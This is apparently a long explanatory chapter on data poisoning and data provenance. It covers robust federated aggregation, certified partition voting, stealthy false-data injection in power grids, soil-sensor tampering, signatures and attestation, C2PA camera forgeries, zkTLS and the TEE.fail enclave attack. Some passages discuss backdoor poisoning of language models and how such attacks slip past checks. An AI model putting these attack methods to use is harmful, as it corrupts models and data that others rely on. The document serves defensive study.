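When hospitals train a model together, there are few participants to outweigh a false one. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested robust rules on real medical data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions. To tolerate one attacker, Krum needs at least five participants and Bulyan needs seven, so neither can do so in a group of four.

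An honest majority of hospitals can also hold a minority of the data. In a set of skin images from six centres, one centre had 53.4 percent of the training images. If the server weights the median by the amount of data, that centre's value is always the median, and the other five have almost no influence. When Malkani made this centre malicious, the attack itself lowered accuracy by 25.1 points with the weighted median, but by only 3.8 points when every centre counted equally. In both cases the model lost further accuracy because it no longer had the centre's honest data, which no voting rule can replace.

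Equal votes can make a model less accurate when nobody is attacking. On the skin images, the usual weighted average reached 54.8 percent accuracy and the unweighted median reached 44.3 percent. Robust rules give less influence to participants whose updates are unusual, and an honest hospital with unusual patients sends updates that look much like an attacker's. In a study of heart disease, the median gave a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients about half the influence it would have had with an equal share.

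### Partition voting

When a developer holds all the training data, it can limit each example's influence by deciding which models learn from it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a method that works in four steps:

1. Compute a number from each training example, for instance by adding up an image's pixel values.
2. Use that number to assign the example to one of k partitions.
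3. Train a separate model on each partition.
4. Give each new input to all k models and return the most common answer.

An inserted example goes into one partition, so it can change the vote of at most one model. The assignment must depend only on the example itself, because if the developer assigned examples to partitions in rotation, one extra example at the start would move every later example to a different partition.

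Suppose 50 models classify an image, and 35 vote for "cat" and 15 for "dog". Each corrupted vote takes one from "cat" and can add one to "dog", so it narrows the gap by two. After nine corrupted votes the result is 26 to 24, still "cat". After ten it is 25 to 25, and the answer depends on the rule for breaking ties. In general, if the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result is safe against

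⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

inserted or deleted examples. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the old version may leave one partition and the new one may enter another.

Attackers have beaten some other defences by adapting to them, but this one has a proof that covers every possible poison, even if the attacker knows the whole method and chooses the examples perfectly. The proof makes an assumption about how many poisoned examples got in, but none about how many of the web's authors are honest.

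The method can often tolerate only a small number of poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against only nine inserted images. On the easier task of recognising handwritten digits, they could do so against more than 500. In a variant for attackers who can change only labels, every model also learns from all the images without their labels. This variant can tolerate over 300 changed labels on CIFAR-10. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by letting each partition help train several models.

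A language model would need far more partitions. In the worst case, the 250 documents that can plant a simple backdoor would each fall into a different partition and corrupt its vote. The winning answer would be guaranteed only if it led by more than 500 votes, so the developer would need at least 501 models, and with exactly 501 they would all have to agree. Dividing 10 trillion tokens among 501 models would leave each with about 20 billion, not much more than the smallest models in that study used. The developer would have 501 weak models instead of one strong one, and would have to run them all for every answer.

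The worst case is probably much too pessimistic, because it assumes that a single document can corrupt a model, when even 100 failed to plant the backdoor. If corrupting each model took 250 documents, an attacker would need 62,750 documents to corrupt 251 of the 501 models. That is only an estimate, and the proof guarantees no protection beyond its own limit.

Partition voting also does little against a false claim that appears in every partition. If the Pravda network's reported 3.6 million articles were spread evenly over 501 partitions, each would contain about 7,200 of them before any filtering, so all the models could learn the same false claims and agree on them.

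### Consistent false readings in a power grid

Sources that measure different things can check one another in a way that a hundred identical thermometers can't. Power grids use this. Software estimates the state of the grid from many meters and raises an alarm if the readings don't fit together. In a simplified model, the readings are

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings and x the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid's state. H is a table, known from the grid's layout, that gives the reading each meter should show for any x, and e is small random error. There are more meters than unknowns, so the software picks the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best:

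x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

It then checks the **residual**, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the readings and the values predicted from the estimate. A single faulty meter usually makes the residual large.

In a **false data injection** attack, the attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. Suppose a = Hc, where c is any change in the grid's state that the attacker wants the operator to believe in. Then:

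1. The new estimate is (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c.
2. The new residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c).
3. The two Hc terms cancel, which leaves z − Hx̂, the old residual.

The estimate is wrong by c, and the alarm is no more likely to sound than before.

Consider three substations, A, B and C, joined in a triangle by identical lines. Power flows along a line in proportion to the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends, so in this model the flow from A to C must equal the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C. The table shows what happens when the attacker changes one meter or two:

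| | A to B | B to C | A to C | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flows | 10 | 5 | 15 | Yes |
| One false reading | 10 | 5 | 18 | No |
| Two false readings | 13 | 5 | 18 | Yes |

The attacker needs two of the three meters in this small grid, a majority, but may need only a few out of thousands in a large one. To fake a change at one substation, the attacker has to falsify only the meters whose readings depend on that substation, mostly those on the lines that meet there. Even if the vast majority of the grid's meters are accurate, almost none of them measure anything that would contradict the false readings.

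The operator can prevent this by securing the right meters. In the triangle, securing two of them is enough, because their readings determine the third. If only the A-to-B meter is secured, the attacker has to leave its reading at 10 but can still report 10, 8 and 18. In general, the readings from the secured meters must be enough to determine the whole state of the grid.

The attacker also needs to know H and change the right meters together. Keeping the grid's layout secret makes the attack harder, but many employees and contractors know it.

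### Soil sensors that respond differently

When a landowner dries a field to get paid for more carbon than its soil holds, every sensor reports what it measures and nobody falsifies a report, so looking for a dishonest minority is useless. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, October 2026) works out when the readings can still reveal the tampering.

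In their model, sensor i reads

yᵢ = θ + αᵢs + error

where θ is the true carbon content, s is the amount of tampering, and αᵢ is how strongly that sensor responds to it. The operator knows each αᵢ from earlier calibration.

Suppose two sensors have sensitivities of 1 and 3 and read 12 and 16. Leaving out random error,

θ + s = 12

θ + 3s = 16

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2s = 4, so the tampering is 2 and the true value is 10. A simple average would have given 14.

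Now suppose both sensors have a sensitivity of 1. Both read 12, so both give the equation θ + s = 12. The true value could be 12 with no tampering, 10 with tampering of 2, or 5 with tampering of 7. A thousand more sensors with the same sensitivity would give the same equation. In the power grid notation, the tampering has the form Hc, because it changes the readings exactly as a real increase in carbon would.

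Song and colleagues prove that if the sensors' sensitivities differ, a payment rule can identify tampering and make honesty the landowner's best choice. They also prove that when the sensitivities are all equal, no rule based only on the reports can do so unless it sometimes pays less for more carbon.

In practice the sensitivities must differ by a lot. Suppose they are 1 and 1.1, with the same true value of 10 and tampering of 2. The sensors should read 12 and 12.2, but a random error makes the second read 13.2. Solving the equations then gives tampering of 12 and a true value of 0. With sensitivities of 1 and 3, the same error would move the estimated true value only from 10 to 9.5.

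#### Tests on European soil

Song and colleagues tested the idea with 37,280 European soil samples, each with a laboratory carbon measurement and a spectrum, a record of how much light the soil reflects at each wavelength. They trained eight machine learning models to estimate carbon from the spectra and used these models as the sensors. They measured each model's sensitivity by mathematically altering the spectra to imitate a change in moisture. On a scale where the most sensitive model is 1, the least sensitive was 0.004.

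They then simulated tampering and compared several ways of combining the estimates:

| Method | Overstatement at full tampering | Typical error with no tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by each model's precision | 57% | 24% |
| Median | 55% | 28% |
| Solving for carbon and tampering together | −1.3% | 57% |

The median did hardly better than the average, because drying shifted nearly all the models' estimates in the same direction. Solving for both unknowns removed almost all of the overstatement but more than doubled the typical error for honest landowners. Song and colleagues argue that random errors are less of a problem for a carbon market than a consistent overstatement, because they average out over many fields. That averaging might not help the owner of a single field.

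The 57 percent also depends on how much tampering the simulation assumes. "Full" tampering raises the most sensitive model's estimate by an amount equal to the soil's true carbon content. An unweighted average then overstates the carbon by 53 percent because the eight models' sensitivities average 0.53. The simulation doesn't show that a landowner could cause errors this large by drying a real field.

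Another test ran the trained models on spectra altered to imitate wetter soil. As the simulated moisture rose, the ordinary methods' errors went from about +14 percent to between −47 and −55 percent, while the joint method's errors stayed between +17 and +26 percent. The joint method was about one-seventh as sensitive to moisture, but it still overestimated carbon because the models themselves did.

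#### Deposits and remaining weaknesses

A market could instead pay according to the more precise average and confiscate a deposit when the readings suggest tampering, but the readings are too noisy for this to work well. A test that wrongly flags 5 percent of honest landowners catches only 7.7 percent of those who tamper by 20 percent of the true value, and 29.4 percent of those who tamper by 100 percent.

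Song and colleagues calculate that, on one hectare, tampering by 20 percent would add $483 to an honest income of $4,269, and that deterring it would take a deposit of $17,785. With a 5 percent rate of false accusations, an honest landowner would lose an average of about $890 per round, a fifth of that income.

The method also requires knowing how sensitive the sensors are relative to one another. The carbon estimate stays correct if every sensor becomes twice as sensitive with age, but not if only one changes. In the earlier example, doubling both sensitivities would change the readings to 14 and 22. The old equations would still give a true value of 10, though they would overstate the tampering as 4. Song and colleagues had no measurements of the same soils both wet and dry, and they don't know whether the sensitivities are stable across seasons and soil types.

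A landowner might also find a treatment other than drying that affects all the sensors about equally. Detecting several kinds of tampering requires sensors that respond differently to each, and at least one more sensor than there are kinds. The people who submit the readings could also cheat. The system pays them according to how well their reports predict one another's, so a few who inflate their numbers lose money. But if all eight add the same amount, their payments don't change and the inflated total looks like real carbon. Even perfect sensors can't show whether a soil sample came from the field the landowner is paid for.

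## Proving where data came from

A landowner who sends in soil from a richer field defeats every comparison of sensors, because that soil really does contain more carbon. The buyer needs to know which field it came from. For data, the equivalent is provenance, a record of where the data came from and what people have done to it since. Such a record can support four different claims:

- The data has not changed since a certain time.
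- A named person or organisation signed it.
- A particular device or program produced it.
- It is true.

Cryptography can give strong evidence for all of these except truth.

### A thermometer that signs its readings

Users can detect a replaced model file by checking its **hash**, a short code computed from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any file into a 256-bit code, and changing one letter of the file changes about half of those bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

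Suppose the weather station in Central Park publishes the hash of each day's reading. If somebody later changes 87 to 84 in the archive, the hash no longer matches. But an attacker who can also replace the published hash leaves no trace, so the station needs a **signature** as well:

1. The station computes the hash h of its message.
2. It uses its private key to compute a signature s from h, and publishes the message with s.
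3. A reader computes h again from the message.
4. The reader uses the station's public key to check that s fits h.

Anyone who alters the message needs a new signature, which only the private key can produce. The reader must also know that the public key belongs to the station. Usually a certificate authority, an organisation that verifies who owns which key, signs a statement confirming this. The protection fails if someone steals the private key or if the checking software is faulty, as it was at Bonzo Lend.

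A signature also doesn't show that the signers knew what they were signing. In 2025 thieves took $1.5 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit by corrupting the software that prepared its transactions. Monperrus describes how the software altered a transfer before several authorised people signed it. The transfer looked legitimate on their screens, and every signature was valid.

The station's owner could also copy the key to a laptop and sign invented readings. **Attestation** prevents this by tying the key to a piece of hardware:

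1. At the factory, a chip generates a private key that never leaves it, and the manufacturer signs the matching public key.
2. When the device starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it is running.
3. The chip signs each reading together with that hash and a fresh random number from whoever requested the reading, so that nobody can present an old attestation as new.
4. The recipient checks both signatures and compares the software's hash with that of the approved program.

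Now somebody holds a hot object beside the thermometer. The air touching the sensor reaches 87°F, the approved software records 87, and the chip signs that reading. Every check passes because each one covers only what happened after the measurement.

| Claim | Evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Hash | The data was false when somebody computed the hash |
| Signed by a named party | Signature and certificate | A thief had the key, or somebody deceived the signer |
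| Produced by a given device or program | Attestation | Somebody broke into the chip, or manipulated what the device measures |
| True | A second instrument, a witness or the source's reputation | Any of these can be mistaken |

A source's reputation is often enough reason to trust its data. Caldarelli gives the example of degree certificates that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) records on a blockchain. Anyone can put a fake MIT certificate there, but only MIT can sign one with its key. An employer who trusts MIT has little reason to doubt a signed certificate, although neither the signature nor the blockchain shows that the student passed the exams.

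### Signed datasets and the steps in between

A developer can protect a dataset of a billion documents with one signature. The usual method is to hash every document, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until a single hash remains, which the developer signs. Anyone who has that hash can check that a document belongs to the dataset with only about 30 other hashes, because doubling 30 times gives just over a billion. This stops an attacker from replacing images after they have been listed in the dataset.

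But developers rarely train on documents exactly as they collected them. They strip menus, remove duplicates and sometimes have a model rephrase the text, and each step changes the hash. A useful record must therefore list the input, program and output of every step. *Trusted Compute Units* (2025) criticises existing provenance systems, including the PROV specification from the web standards body W3C, for describing data without verifying the computations that produced it. Without that verification, an entry could show that a filter turned file A into file B when an employee had added 250 documents to B by hand.

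An auditor could run the filter again and compare the hashes, if the filter gives the same output every time. Repeating the work for the whole dataset takes a lot of computation, and a small sample would probably miss a small attack. In a dataset of a billion documents, a random check of 1,000 would almost certainly find at least one altered document if someone had altered 1 percent of them, but the chance would be only about 1 in 4,000 if they had altered 250.

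### Content credentials and the flying pug

The best-known provenance system for pictures, video and sound is a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program attaches **content credentials** to a file. These are signed records of how the file was made and edited, and a hash binds them to the content.

More products now support content credentials. Canon (2026) introduced a C2PA system for news organisations in May 2026, initially for two camera models in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google Messages began to display credentials on Android phones. The app doesn't label anything as real or fake, and it can't show the history of a file without credentials. Most pictures still have none, so a missing credential means very little.

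Nikon made its first attempt at C2PA signing in August 2025, when it added the feature to its Z6III camera through a service aimed at media organisations and others who need a high level of trust. Within about a week, the company had confirmed a security flaw. The photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could be made to sign image data that its sensor had not captured. He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

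Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. But cameras that already held a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. The tools for checking credentials also did not look for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the pug until Horshack turned that check on. Horshack thought Nikon had done all it could and asked the developers of one tool to make the check automatic.

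Nikon also told honest photographers that the credentials on pictures they had already taken were no longer valid as proof. Revoking a certificate invalidates the credentials on every picture signed under it, whether forged or genuine.

The problem affects more than one manufacturer. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (August 2026), Buchanan showed an AI-generated image that passed as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds C2PA's highest security rating.

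#### Signing at the sensor

Apple (2026) criticises C2PA systems for attaching credentials only after the camera's software has processed the picture, by which time an attacker who controls the software may already have changed it. Apple's alternative is Reference Image, an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. In this mode, the camera sensor signs the raw pixels before the phone's operating system receives them. Apple's servers later check that signature, turn the pixels into a viewable picture and sign the result.

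The phone also records when the picture could have been taken. It collects a signed timestamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average and requests another after each shot. A photo with timestamps of 2:50 and 3:06 must have been taken between those times, even if someone set the phone's clock wrong.

Apple also aimed to protect privacy. Content credentials can link a picture to a device or a person, which may endanger someone who photographs police violence. All Reference Images have the same Apple signature, so outsiders can't tell whether two came from the same phone, and Apple can revoke a forgery without exposing the photographer. Developers objected that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud service, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

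If someone photographs a fake image on a screen, the sensor would sign the photo as readily as one of a real event, because the light reaching it is real in both cases. This is the same problem as the heated thermometer. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) notes that Apple analyses the raw data for signs of fraud, but its technical paper doesn't specify whether this includes pictures of screens. Gregory has campaigned for such camera modes for over a decade and considers Apple's method of capture the most reliable so far.

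Sony advertises that its Camera Authenticity Solution, which covers only still photos, can check whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen. A depth check could expose a photographed screen but not a staged scene with real actors.

### Proving what a website served

Oracles often get their facts from websites, and users have to trust them to pass those facts on accurately. Websites encrypt their connections with a protocol called TLS, in which the server proves its identity and then agrees on a secret session key with the visitor. But TLS doesn't sign the data it carries, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. An oracle visiting a website has the same session key as the server and could have written both sides of the conversation, so a saved copy doesn't prove to anyone else what the server sent.

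One solution, **Town Crier**, visits the website using a program that runs in protected hardware. The program receives the site's address, a question and, if necessary, an encrypted password. It fetches the page, works out the answer, and returns it with an attestation that this particular program produced it.

**DECO** doesn't need special hardware, and the website doesn't have to cooperate or change anything, according to *DECO* (2019). Suppose Alice wants to prove to a lender's oracle that her bank balance is above $10,000:

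1. Alice and the oracle open the connection to her bank together, so that each has only part of the session key. To the bank, this looks like an ordinary visit.
2. The bank sends her balance.
3. Alice commits to the bank's reply, which means that she sends the oracle a code that fixes the reply without revealing it. She can't forge one, because she lacks the oracle's part of the key.
4. Alice gives the oracle a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the balance in the reply is above $10,000, which reveals nothing else about it.

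In a simpler version, Alice's connection passes through the oracle, which keeps a copy of the encrypted messages so she can't substitute others later. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a third arrangement, in which a notary takes the oracle's place and signs a commitment to the whole conversation. Alice can then show selected parts of it to anyone who trusts the notary. She and the notary could forge the conversation if they conspired, because they would have the whole key between them.

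The industry calls all of these "zkTLS", although Town Crier uses no zero-knowledge proofs. Several versions are in commercial use, according to *πCreds* (2026), and Chainlink has built both Town Crier and DECO into its products.

These proofs are a good defence against report falsification. If the Weather Service's website listed New York's high as 84, an oracle could not prove that the site listed 87. But if someone heated the thermometer and the site listed 87 as a result, the proof would be valid even though the temperature was wrong. Similarly, the journalist who invented a hot dog championship could have obtained a valid proof of the web page describing it.

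The proofs also depend on certificate authorities to confirm which server belongs to the Weather Service. Liu and colleagues object that this conflicts with the aim of doing without central authorities. DECO's method suits fairly simple statements, such as a person's age or credit status. Running it for every page in a crawl of trillions of tokens would be a much larger task.

Website proofs could be more practical for AI oracles, which read only a few pages per question. *πCreds* explains that, with protected hardware, a single attestation can cover both the page a program fetched and the answer a model gave after reading it. Users would then know which model had read which page, but they would still have to decide whether to believe the page.

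### Secure chips in the wrong hands

Town Crier and similar systems run in a **trusted execution environment** (TEE), also called a secure enclave. This is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner should not be able to see or change what happens inside.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on these chips: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small circuit between the computer and its memory. The first two worked only on an older type of memory, but TEE.fail also works on the type current servers use.

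In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their interposer for less than $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. Their attack worked because these chips encrypt memory deterministically. The same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted, which lets an observer recognise repeated values without decrypting them. This was enough to extract the attestation key from Intel machines with every security update installed.

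Anyone with this key can forge attestations. The researchers could run an unprotected program and still certify that it was inside a genuine Intel enclave. They also passed off another computer's attestation for an Nvidia graphics processor as their own, which could make an AI model seem to run on protected hardware. They showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks for Ethereum, could read the service's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

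Intel repeated in its announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that its chips' protections do not cover physical attacks of this type. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replies that enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access.

The disagreement is partly about who owns the machine. Manufacturers designed these server chips for data centres, where the operator guards the building. Many blockchain services let anyone join with a computer at home, and they use the chips because they don't want to trust its owner. An attestation from a guarded data centre is still fairly good evidence, but one from the home computer of somebody who profits from false data is much weaker.

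Some blockchain services now check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. Either measure makes the attack harder, but users then have to trust the data centre or whoever compiles the list. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with a software update.

Sensors have the same weakness in principle, because the owner of a weather station can open it in private and may earn money from its readings. TEE.fail attacked server memory, so it doesn't show that the small chips in sensors are equally easy to break. Many sensors have no such chip. Liu and colleagues note that industrial networks mix many kinds of device, and that not all of them can be relied on to support a TEE.

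### A perfect record of false data

Some developers propose recording training data on a blockchain, or on another ledger that people can add to but not alter. Usually the ledger would hold only hashes, because the data itself is too large and often private.

This could be useful in federated learning, where participants normally have to trust the server. Each device would publish a hash of its update before the server combined the updates. A participant could then confirm that its hash was on the published list, and an auditor with access to the updates could recalculate the average. A server that secretly dropped or changed an update would risk discovery.

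But does a tamper-proof ledger protect the model if the data was false on entry? Let D₀ be the clean data and D₁ the poison, both already present when the ledger records them. The ledger guarantees that the developer trains on exactly that data, so the result is

Θ = T(D₀ ∪ D₁)

In the earlier example of 100 electricity meters, one meter multiplied its update by 100 and took over the shared model. A ledger would accurately record that update, and the auditor would confirm that the server had included it correctly. The developer would still get the same poisoned model as without a ledger.

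What matters is whether the data became false before or after somebody recorded its hash:

| Attack | When the data becomes false | Does the hash reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing images at addresses that a dataset lists | After recording | Yes |
| An employee altering a stored dataset | After recording | Yes |
| A false Wikipedia edit just before a snapshot | Before | No |
| Planted comments on web pages | Before | No |
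| A heated thermometer | Before | No |
| A malicious update from a federated device | Before | No |

A ledger protects against tampering by people who handle the data after collection, but most of the attacks that outsiders can carry out happen earlier. A ledger might also do harm if people take "on the blockchain" to mean "verified".

Because the ledger is permanent, its operator can correct a wrong reading only by adding a new entry, which everyone who uses the data has to notice. Personal data on the ledger also couldn't be deleted on request, which is another reason to store only hashes.

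### After somebody finds the poison

Defenders of provenance mostly argue that it helps people respond when data turns out to be false, not that it proves the data true.

Knowing where data came from lets investigators search fewer documents for poison. In the earlier base-rate example, a good filter flagged 990 poisoned documents and about 10 million clean ones. Suppose one contributor supplied all 1,000 poisoned documents in that dataset, along with 4,000 clean ones. If investigators trace one bad answer to this contributor and run the filter only on the contributor's documents, it flags the same 990 poisoned documents but only 40 clean ones.

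Provenance records also make a recall possible. A developer who learns that a supplier was dishonest can look up which datasets and models used the supplier's data, remove that data, and retrain the models. Retraining is still expensive, and a recall doesn't help a blockchain lender whose money is already gone.

Finally, a signature gives a customer better evidence for a liability claim, because a company that signed a dataset can't easily say that somebody else altered it later. This raises q, the chance of punishment, in the profit condition p·G > C + q·F. For the bettor who considered heating the thermometer in New York, raising q from 5 to 15 percent was enough to make cheating unprofitable.

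All three benefits depend on signatures identifying who is responsible for the data. An attacker who can open 1,000 accounts for free can plant one document from each, so no contributor stands out. A signature may also identify the wrong party. At Charles de Gaulle, it would have confirmed which weather station produced the odd readings, which nobody doubted, but it would not have shown who had been standing beside the station.

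### Web text that nobody signed

The main obstacle for language models is that the text of ordinary web pages is unsigned. A developer who trained only on signed documents would lose most of the trillions of tokens that a leading model needs.

A crawler can create a partial record by saving the address, time and hash of every page it collects. This record shows what the crawler received, which helps with recalls, but not who wrote the page. If a stranger posts a false medical claim in the comments on a hospital's website, the record will list the hospital as the source.

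Requiring signatures would also favour organisations over individuals. A newspaper can manage keys and replace them after a theft, but someone who writes about an obscure illness on a personal blog probably won't. Anonymous writers may have good reasons not to sign. Propagandists could sign everything. If the Pravda network signed its 3.6 million articles, readers could be certain where they came from. A developer could then exclude them all at once, but would first have to decide not to trust the network.

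Proving where data came from is most practical when the data is valuable, the sources are few and someone can be held accountable. Fine-tuning sets, medical records and price feeds meet these conditions far better than a general web crawl.

### What official guidance and law ask for

In May 2025 security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). (The NSA is the US National Security Agency.) It is advice rather than law, and it mainly addresses organisations that use AI in their work, including defence contractors, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Among other things, it recommends that they:

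- keep a signed record of data changes that people can add to but not alter
- use hashes to detect changes in storage or transit
- sign the original data, and have whoever revises it sign the new version, with methods that should withstand future quantum computers
- process data in secure enclaves
- ask suppliers of datasets and models to certify that they know of no compromised data in them
- check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop the run if the check fails

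The agencies' guidance notes that content credentials alone can't show whether content is "true", and that web crawls have no trusted curator to catch malicious edits and no original version to hash. For web crawls, the agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. They advise organisations that can't afford to check their data not to use web crawls until some infrastructure for trust exists.

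Some of the advice now looks doubtful. The agencies recommend secure enclaves, but the TEE.fail attack on them appeared five months later. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but judging by later experiments by Souly and colleagues, this would do little against a simple backdoor. The guidance treats abrupt changes in a model's inputs or performance as the more likely sign of an attack and gradual ones as probably natural, so an attacker could avoid suspicion by raising a sensor's reading a little each day.

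Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article doesn't prescribe hashes, signatures or any other technique. Article 10 also requires providers of these systems to manage their data properly, which includes considering where it came from.

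Neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A general-purpose language model isn't automatically a high-risk system, so Article 15 will affect how companies handle poisoned web text mainly when they build such a model into a hiring tool or a similar product.
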